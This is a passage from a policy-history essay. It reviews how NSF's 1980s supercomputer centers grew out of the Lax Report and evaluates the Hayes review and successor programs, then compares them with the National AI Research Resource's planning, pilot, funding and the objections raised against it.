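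The Lax panel had asked for a network open to every discipline, and NSF delivered more than the panel had imagined. The centers gave NSF a reason to begin the network, but they were probably not essential. *Letter to NSF* (1983) was addressed to NSF's director in November 1983, before the agency had a supercomputing office. It discussed a "science network" and opened with the growth of academic networks over the previous fifteen years.

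### How much the Lax Report caused

Official accounts give the Lax Report a large role. The Office of Technology Assessment described NSF's expansion as a direct response to the Lax and Bardon-Curtis reports. Bement and colleagues wrote that the Lax Report set out the need and the Bardon-Curtis report set out a plan for meeting it. They also list a "Fernbach report," presumably by Sidney Fernbach, but don't describe it.

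Walsh instead emphasizes a campaign by university physicists, many with family or intellectual ties to the Manhattan Project. He made this argument in a draft dissertation plan, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding, though he had already interviewed more than 50 people who had helped create the centers or used them. The chronology supports his account. William MacDonald, a physicist at Maryland, had already worked out the communications for a national computing center in *Network communications for a National Computational Facility*, which he wrote for an NSF subcommittee on computing for theorists. This was apparently the subcommittee under William Press that reported in 1981.

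Bell suggested another cause, which he thought might have been a major motive for NSF's program. Cray's supercomputers had come to give more computing per dollar than the VAX, a popular computer that a department could afford. In the late 1970s the VAX and the Cray-1 were about equal on this measure. An average Cray user got only an hour or two a week, and a VAX running day and night could do as much work for that user. Cray then roughly tripled the computing per dollar of its machines, while the VAX's successor arrived two years late. If Bell was right, pressure for supercomputers would have grown in the early 1980s whatever the Lax panel wrote.

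The Lax Report was a product of the campaign. Curtis suggested it and then wrote NSF's answer to it, and Wilson and Smarr argued for the centers that they later ran. The report probably contributed by combining the complaints of separate disciplines into one request that a single NSF office could meet. Without it, physicists might well have obtained a facility for physics, as atmospheric scientists had done with NCAR. The Bardon-Curtis plan influenced the decision to build new centers more than the report did, and Congress had a large influence on how many were built and how quickly.

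The panel's four recommendations also fared very differently. The Office of Technology Assessment published the budget of NSF's supercomputing office for the first three years:

| Purpose ($ million) | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on existing machines | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| New centers other than Cornell | 19.3 | 25.1 | 34.5 |
| Cornell and other experimental machines | 4.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
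| Networks and local access | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Software | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Access received most of the money. Training received the least, but the centers also paid for training from their own budgets. In 1994, for example, they supported 84 university classes with over 2,000 students. NSF did little to develop new supercomputers, which was mainly the job of the Defense Department's research agency.

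Research on software and algorithms fell furthest short of what the panel had wanted, receiving about 3 percent of the office's budget over the three years. Other parts of NSF also funded some of this research, but in 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment still judged knowledge of software and algorithms inadequate for the new parallel machines.

### The Hayes report

By the 1990s workstations were as fast as the supercomputers of a few years earlier, and critics were asking whether NSF still needed the centers. In December 1994 NSF's director, Neal Lane, who had chaired the program's first advisory committee, appointed the task force under Hayes to consider the alternatives, including closure. The task force knew the program well but was hardly detached from it. Three of its eleven members worked for NSF, and another, the chemist Peter Kollman, was a prominent supercomputer user.

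It found that 7,000 to 8,000 people used the centers each year, and that over 21,000 had held accounts since record-keeping began. The number of users peaked in 1992 and then fell slightly, partly because the centers encouraged people with small jobs to move to workstations. Total computing grew by about 30 percent a year until 1992 and by about 115 percent a year after parallel machines arrived. Parallel machines supplied 20 percent of the total in 1992 and 80 percent in 1995. Researchers still asked for at least twice as much time as the centers had.

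In 1994, 4 percent of users (332 people) did 64 percent of the computing. But the boards evidently did not keep giving most of the time to the same people, since only 14 of the 50 project leaders who used the most time in early 1995 had been in the top 50 in 1992.

NSF paid for roughly half of all this. Computer makers were the next largest source, providing discounts, equipment and staff worth 34 to 57 percent of NSF's contribution, depending on the year. States, universities, other agencies and industrial users contributed smaller amounts.

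The evidence on scientific quality was weaker. The task force identified 320 leaders of large projects, who together held NSF grants worth $318 million. It compared reviewers' scores for their proposals with scores for a random sample of NSF grants and found no significant difference. This result is reassuring about the quality of the centers' users, but reviewers had scored the proposals before the research took place, and many of the grants had little to do with the centers. The comparison cannot show how much science would have gone undone without the centers.

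One objection was that "free" computer time distorted research. A scientist might run a huge calculation at a center when a workstation or another graduate student would have been a better use of public money. The task force answered that time on a workstation bought with a grant is also free to the scientist, and that NSF had deliberately made computing attractive to encourage its use. It saw little evidence of harm, since nearly every user of the centers also had a powerful workstation. But that does not show that NSF was dividing its money well between centers and workstations. The task force conceded that an NSF program officer could regard the centers' time as free because it came out of someone else's budget. It thought academic use was too small to distort the commercial market.

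Some critics wanted NSF's scientific divisions to give researchers "green stamps" to spend at whichever center served them best. The centers would have to compete, and the divisions could show how much computing they wanted. The task force liked these aims but feared that the stamps would turn into cash, which researchers would spend on immediate needs until nobody could afford a large machine. The Lax panel had made much the same argument against paying for computing through individual grants.

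To decide whether the program should end, the task force revisited the three reasons for starting it. Some important problems needed the fastest computers, academics had no access to them, and the machines were too expensive for anyone but a few shared centers. It judged that the first and third reasons still held but that the second had become questionable, because researchers could now find powerful machines elsewhere. Its main argument for continuing was that the fastest computers act as a "time machine", giving researchers in some fields results five to ten years before ordinary machines could. This is a good reason to keep a few very large machines but a weaker one to keep four general centers, and the task force did not insist on four. It recommended a new competition for fewer leading sites, each with partners running smaller machines, and a larger role for NSF's scientific divisions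 in allocation.

It was less convincing on collaboration between disciplines. It cited unanimous testimony for general centers over the single-discipline ones Gillespie had favored, and 57 percent of the 513 people who answered its survey agreed. But only 42 percent said the centers had helped them work with people in other fields, while 35 percent said they had not.

### Successor programs

NSF held the competition and in 1997 replaced the centers program with two national partnerships, led by Illinois and San Diego. Cornell and Pittsburgh lost their core funding, although Pittsburgh won money for a new NSF machine in 2000. From 2001 NSF built the TeraGrid, which linked supercomputers at several sites and let researchers apply to use them through a shared process. XSEDE took over that role in 2011. By 2016, according to the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF Advanced Computing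 Infrastructure*, NSF was supporting one leading-edge machine, Blue Waters at Illinois, and a set of smaller systems through XSEDE. The present program, ACCESS, replaced XSEDE in 2022. Researchers can get a modest amount of computer time with a short application, and only the largest requests go through full review by an expert panel.

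## The Lax Report as a precedent for public AI computing

In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of the five centers that NSF set up in the 1980s, took on the job of running the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The program gives American researchers, teachers and students access to computing, data and AI models. Two more of the original five centers, in Illinois and Pittsburgh, supplied machines for its pilot. These institutions have lasted, but it is less clear whether NAIRR's planners had the Lax Report in mind.

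### Who makes the comparison

In their retrospective, Deelman and colleagues judged how far the country had fulfilled each of the panel's four recommendations. They found that networks and access had improved, but that gaps remained in training, the upkeep of scientific software and hardware suited to science. In the 1980s, NSF's supercomputing office had spent little on software, training or developing new machines. Those early budgets cannot by themselves explain today's gaps, because forty years of other decisions followed. Still, agencies seem to find access the easiest part of the Lax program to fund.

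The same seven researchers came closer to AI policy in *High-performance computing at a crossroads* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025). The Science article called for a ten-year national plan for scientific computing and named NAIRR as a program with ideas to build on. It did not mention the Lax Report.

The main text and notes of the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) mention neither the Lax Report nor NSFNET. The task force modeled NAIRR's governance on US synchrotrons and neutron sources, large instruments that one agency oversees for scientists from many fields. It did want to reuse software and practices from ACCESS, the current descendant of the NSF centers program. Still, the resemblances between NAIRR and the 1980s program more likely reflect responses to a similar problem than direct copying.

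In both cases, some of the advocates stood to gain. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), an early blueprint, discloses that Stanford had lobbied Congress for the law creating the task force. The task force's members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas center that now helps San Diego run NAIRR; and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, which sells the kind of service the plan would buy. The Lax panel, by contrast, had no member from a computer maker.

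### What the task force planned

The task force had 12 members from government, universities and private organizations. It put the cost of NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources. Agencies would spend $750 million on new resources every two years and replace each resource after six years. A separate organization would run the program day to day for about $60 million a year, but it would not own most of the computers.

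Most of the computing would come from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and that most AI work relies on. The NAIRR Task Force wanted NAIRR to open with 48 to 60 million hours a year on computers with four GPUs each. That would be enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or to give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and let 40 teams work on models the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If the total were 50 million hours, each of those teams would use about 625,000 hours, as much as 625 ordinary users. Kenneth Wilson faced the same choice in 1982 and proposed reserving the largest machines for a few programs.

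Capacity would triple by the end of the second year, enough for 150,000 people. This target seems inconsistent with the $2.25 billion budget. The task force based its estimate on one agency's computing program, where meeting demand would have cost about $53,000 per user over six years. At that rate, the budget would cover about 42,000 people. The task force said its figures made no allowance for falling GPU prices, so cheaper chips might make up part of the difference, but it did not reconcile the two numbers.

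It also had trouble defining whom it was planning for. Only about 900 computer science faculty members had published five or more AI papers since 2016. A search across all academic departments found 14,619 researchers with at least five, and more than 400,000 people at American institutions with at least one. These counts were progress, since the Lax panel had not measured demand at all, but the estimate of demand still depended mostly on who was included.

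### What exists so far

NSF launched the pilot in January 2024. According to the American Institute of Physics, the public computing came from machines at the Illinois, Pittsburgh and Texas centers and at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Representative Frank Lucas pointed out that Oak Ridge's Summit was due to retire that October, less than halfway through the pilot, and asked how the agencies would replace the lost capacity. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the pilot also connected researchers with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and was originally due to expire in January 2026.

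NSF counts over 800 research projects, thousands of "innovators and students" and more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego center, reports about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years. By either count, the pilot reached far fewer people than the 50,000 the task force had hoped to serve at the start. Still, it avoided the outcome Robert Gillespie had feared for underfunded pilots, and NSF takes its use as proof of demand. However, a count of projects doesn't show how much computing each one received or how many applicants received none.

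Planning for a permanent version went on during the pilot. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Jha and Gil, 2024) describes an NSF workshop in May 2024 where experts in AI and research computing discussed what that version would need.

On September 1, 2026, the San Diego center announced that it would set up the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will build a single portal for the program, coordinate the suppliers of computing and data, train and support users, and move parts of the pilot into the permanent program. NSF is paying $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force had wanted more than eight times as much for the same kind of organization. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported a planned $35 million a year. That figure was probably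 the five-year total misreported as annual, unless NSF cut the plan by four-fifths within a year.

Three weeks earlier, NSF had announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to expand access to computing. The hubs resemble the regional centers that were the Lax panel's third route to access. The program also seeks help from the states, as in the 1980s.

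None of this amounts to the program the task force designed. The task force drafted a law authorizing $440 million a year for fiscal years 2023 through 2028. Members of Congress introduced a bill to establish NAIRR, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023 and again in 2025. The September 2026 announcements from NSF and the San Diego center mention neither such a law nor an appropriation of that size.

The stated purpose has also shifted. In 2023 the task force listed four goals: innovation, a more diverse group of researchers, capacity and trustworthy AI. Bruch's 2026 list no longer includes diversity, and a leader of the new center ties the center to the Genesis Mission, a White House program to speed up science with AI.

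### Owners, money and rivals

The two periods differ most in who owns the leading machines. In 1982 most American supercomputers belonged to the government or to laboratories it funded, so the government could open its machines to outsiders or buy more of the same model. Today AI companies own the leading machines for AI and build them on a scale that no research agency's ordinary budget could match. The NAIRR Task Force capped its largest award at $200 million over six years, including about $90 million for equipment.

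The change is clearer in yearly spending. NSF planned to spend about $40 million a year on its five centers, or roughly $120 million in today's prices, which have about tripled since then. Microsoft is a convenient company to compare because it said in January 2025 how much it planned to spend on AI data centers that fiscal year.

| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Five NSF centers, as planned in the 1980s, in today's dollars | $120 million |
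| NAIRR, as planned in 2023, in 2022 dollars | $440 million |
| NAIRR Operations Center, from 2026 | $7 million |
| Microsoft's AI data centers, fiscal 2025 | $80 billion |

The task force thus asked for roughly four times what the NSF centers had cost. NSF's new commitments are far less than that. Even if NSF spent the whole $100 million for the hubs in a single year, the hubs and the operations center together would cost $107 million, less than the old centers cost every year. These sums exclude the companies' donations and the machines that NSF and the Department of Energy fund through other programs, so total support for academic AI computing is larger.

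Microsoft's figure is nearly two years old and probably low by now. At that rate, the company would spend NAIRR's planned yearly budget in about two days. Most of its data centers serve paying customers, so its spending is not directly comparable to a research budget. But the gap is so large that even a fully funded NAIRR would not give universities AI machines close to the best in the world, as NSF did for simulation at a few university centers in 1985.

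The people without access are also a somewhat different group. In 1982 even the strongest universities complained of poor access, whereas in 2023 the task force also saw a divide among universities, some of which could afford to take part in advanced AI research while many could not. It also described a "brain drain" of AI researchers to a small number of companies, much as Larry Smarr had described astrophysicists leaving for the weapons laboratories. Neither account distinguishes researchers who left for better computing from those who left for better pay.

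The proposed rules for sharing NAIRR's computing are closer to those of the 1980s. Staff would approve small requests, worth about $1,000 of computing, within two weeks, and expert panels would judge larger ones every quarter. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their research grants, much like the "green stamps" that the Hayes task force feared would turn into cash. The NAIRR Task Force would let researchers use the credits only for computing, data and similar services, and would cap each agency's total. It also added a rule letting researchers ask for more time partway through a project, because they find it very hard to estimate an AI project's needs in advance.

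Both groups also pointed to a foreign rival, Japan in 1982 and China in 2023. The NAIRR Task Force noted that Chinese authors had overtaken Americans in citations of AI journal articles and that China filed far more AI patent applications. The United States still led in AI patents granted and in citations of conference papers. These figures are weak evidence of whether academics in either country had enough computing, so they make the plan more urgent but don't show that it is the right remedy. Deelman and colleagues made a more relevant comparison in Science, noting that China, Japan and the European Union were all pursuing ambitious public supercomputing programs, while the United States had finished its last big one, a $1.8 billion project, in 2024 with no long-term plan to follow it.

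### Objections

Critics can fairly ask what a public program would achieve if its machines stay far behind those of companies. The NAIRR Task Force wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns from data. The task force itself reported that Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had each built a larger model in 2021. The Hayes task force called the NSF centers a "time machine" for academics, but NAIRR would more often let academics study what companies had already done.

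A better defense is that much valuable research does not need the largest machines. The task force mentioned auditing, testing, bias, safety, and the use of AI in other sciences. Testing an existing model usually takes far less computing than training a new one. This defense is weaker for research on how models change as they grow, or on training methods that matter only at the largest scale. A bigger budget would not end the complaints either, because researchers can fill any computer they get, as Wilson told the Lax panel. But NAIRR could give a few large allocations to questions that companies have little reason to study.

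Donated computing can compromise researchers' independence, because a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a company's model may need that company's credits for the next project. Bruch writes that the partnership with industry will advance "open, independent foundational research" but does not explain how NAIRR would protect a project that embarrassed a donor. AI companies have a direct stake in research on their products. Computer makers also made donations to the NSF centers, but Cray had no stake in what an astrophysicist found out about black holes.

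The task force proposed that federal money be the main support and that agencies choose suppliers by competition. This would help because researchers could switch to another supplier. But so little of the planned money is in place that NAIRR probably depends on donors more than the task force intended.

The government might not need to build anything, because it could pay for researchers to use commercial clouds, which rent out computers by the hour. NSF did much the same in 1984, when it bought time from Boeing and others. Russell Wald, who led Stanford's lobbying for the task force, gave the main reply in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). He said Stanford's research had found federal computing seven times cheaper than cloud credits when the machines were in continuous use.

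The last condition matters because an idle machine still costs money. If a public machine costs the same whether busy or idle, Wald's figure means that it breaks even with the cloud when researchers use one-seventh of its hours, or about 14 percent. Even in the slow first year of NSF's program, fiscal 1985, researchers used about 23 percent of the hours allocated. At that level of use, a public machine would cost about 63 cents for every dollar of equivalent cloud computing. But Wald's figure is old, and prices have changed since. Cloud customers can also move to newer chips while a public machine ages.

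So public machines look like the better buy for steady work, while clouds make sense for short bursts of work or for data already stored there. The NAIRR Task Force wanted both, and noted that two commercial clouds already held 36 petabytes (36 million gigabytes) of genetic data from the National Institutes of Health.

Finally, machines that suit AI may not suit the rest of science. Simulations traditionally store each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 decimal digits. AI works well with 16 bits or fewer, and chip designers now serve the AI market, as Deelman and colleagues explain in Science. In the standard 16-bit format, a program that counts up by ones gets stuck at 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. In 64 bits, this happens only after nine quadrillion. A simulation that adds up millions of small changes can therefore go badly wrong in 16 bits.

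Scientists cannot easily order their own chips, because a leading chip factory costs over $10 billion and scientists buy too few chips to justify building one. The Lax panel made a similar argument about supercomputers. Deelman and colleagues suggest making a cheaper version for science by building chips from separately made parts. They also suggest finding methods that tolerate lower precision.

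Software can also split a long number into several short ones, do the arithmetic on the pieces and combine the results. Lockwood notes in *HPC In An AI World* that this technique has reached the accuracy required by the standard supercomputer benchmark, which solves a large system of linear equations. The benchmark suits the technique because the computer does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. Many simulations do little arithmetic per number and spend much of their time waiting for data, and memory has sped up far less than processors have. Faster arithmetic helps those programs little at any precision.
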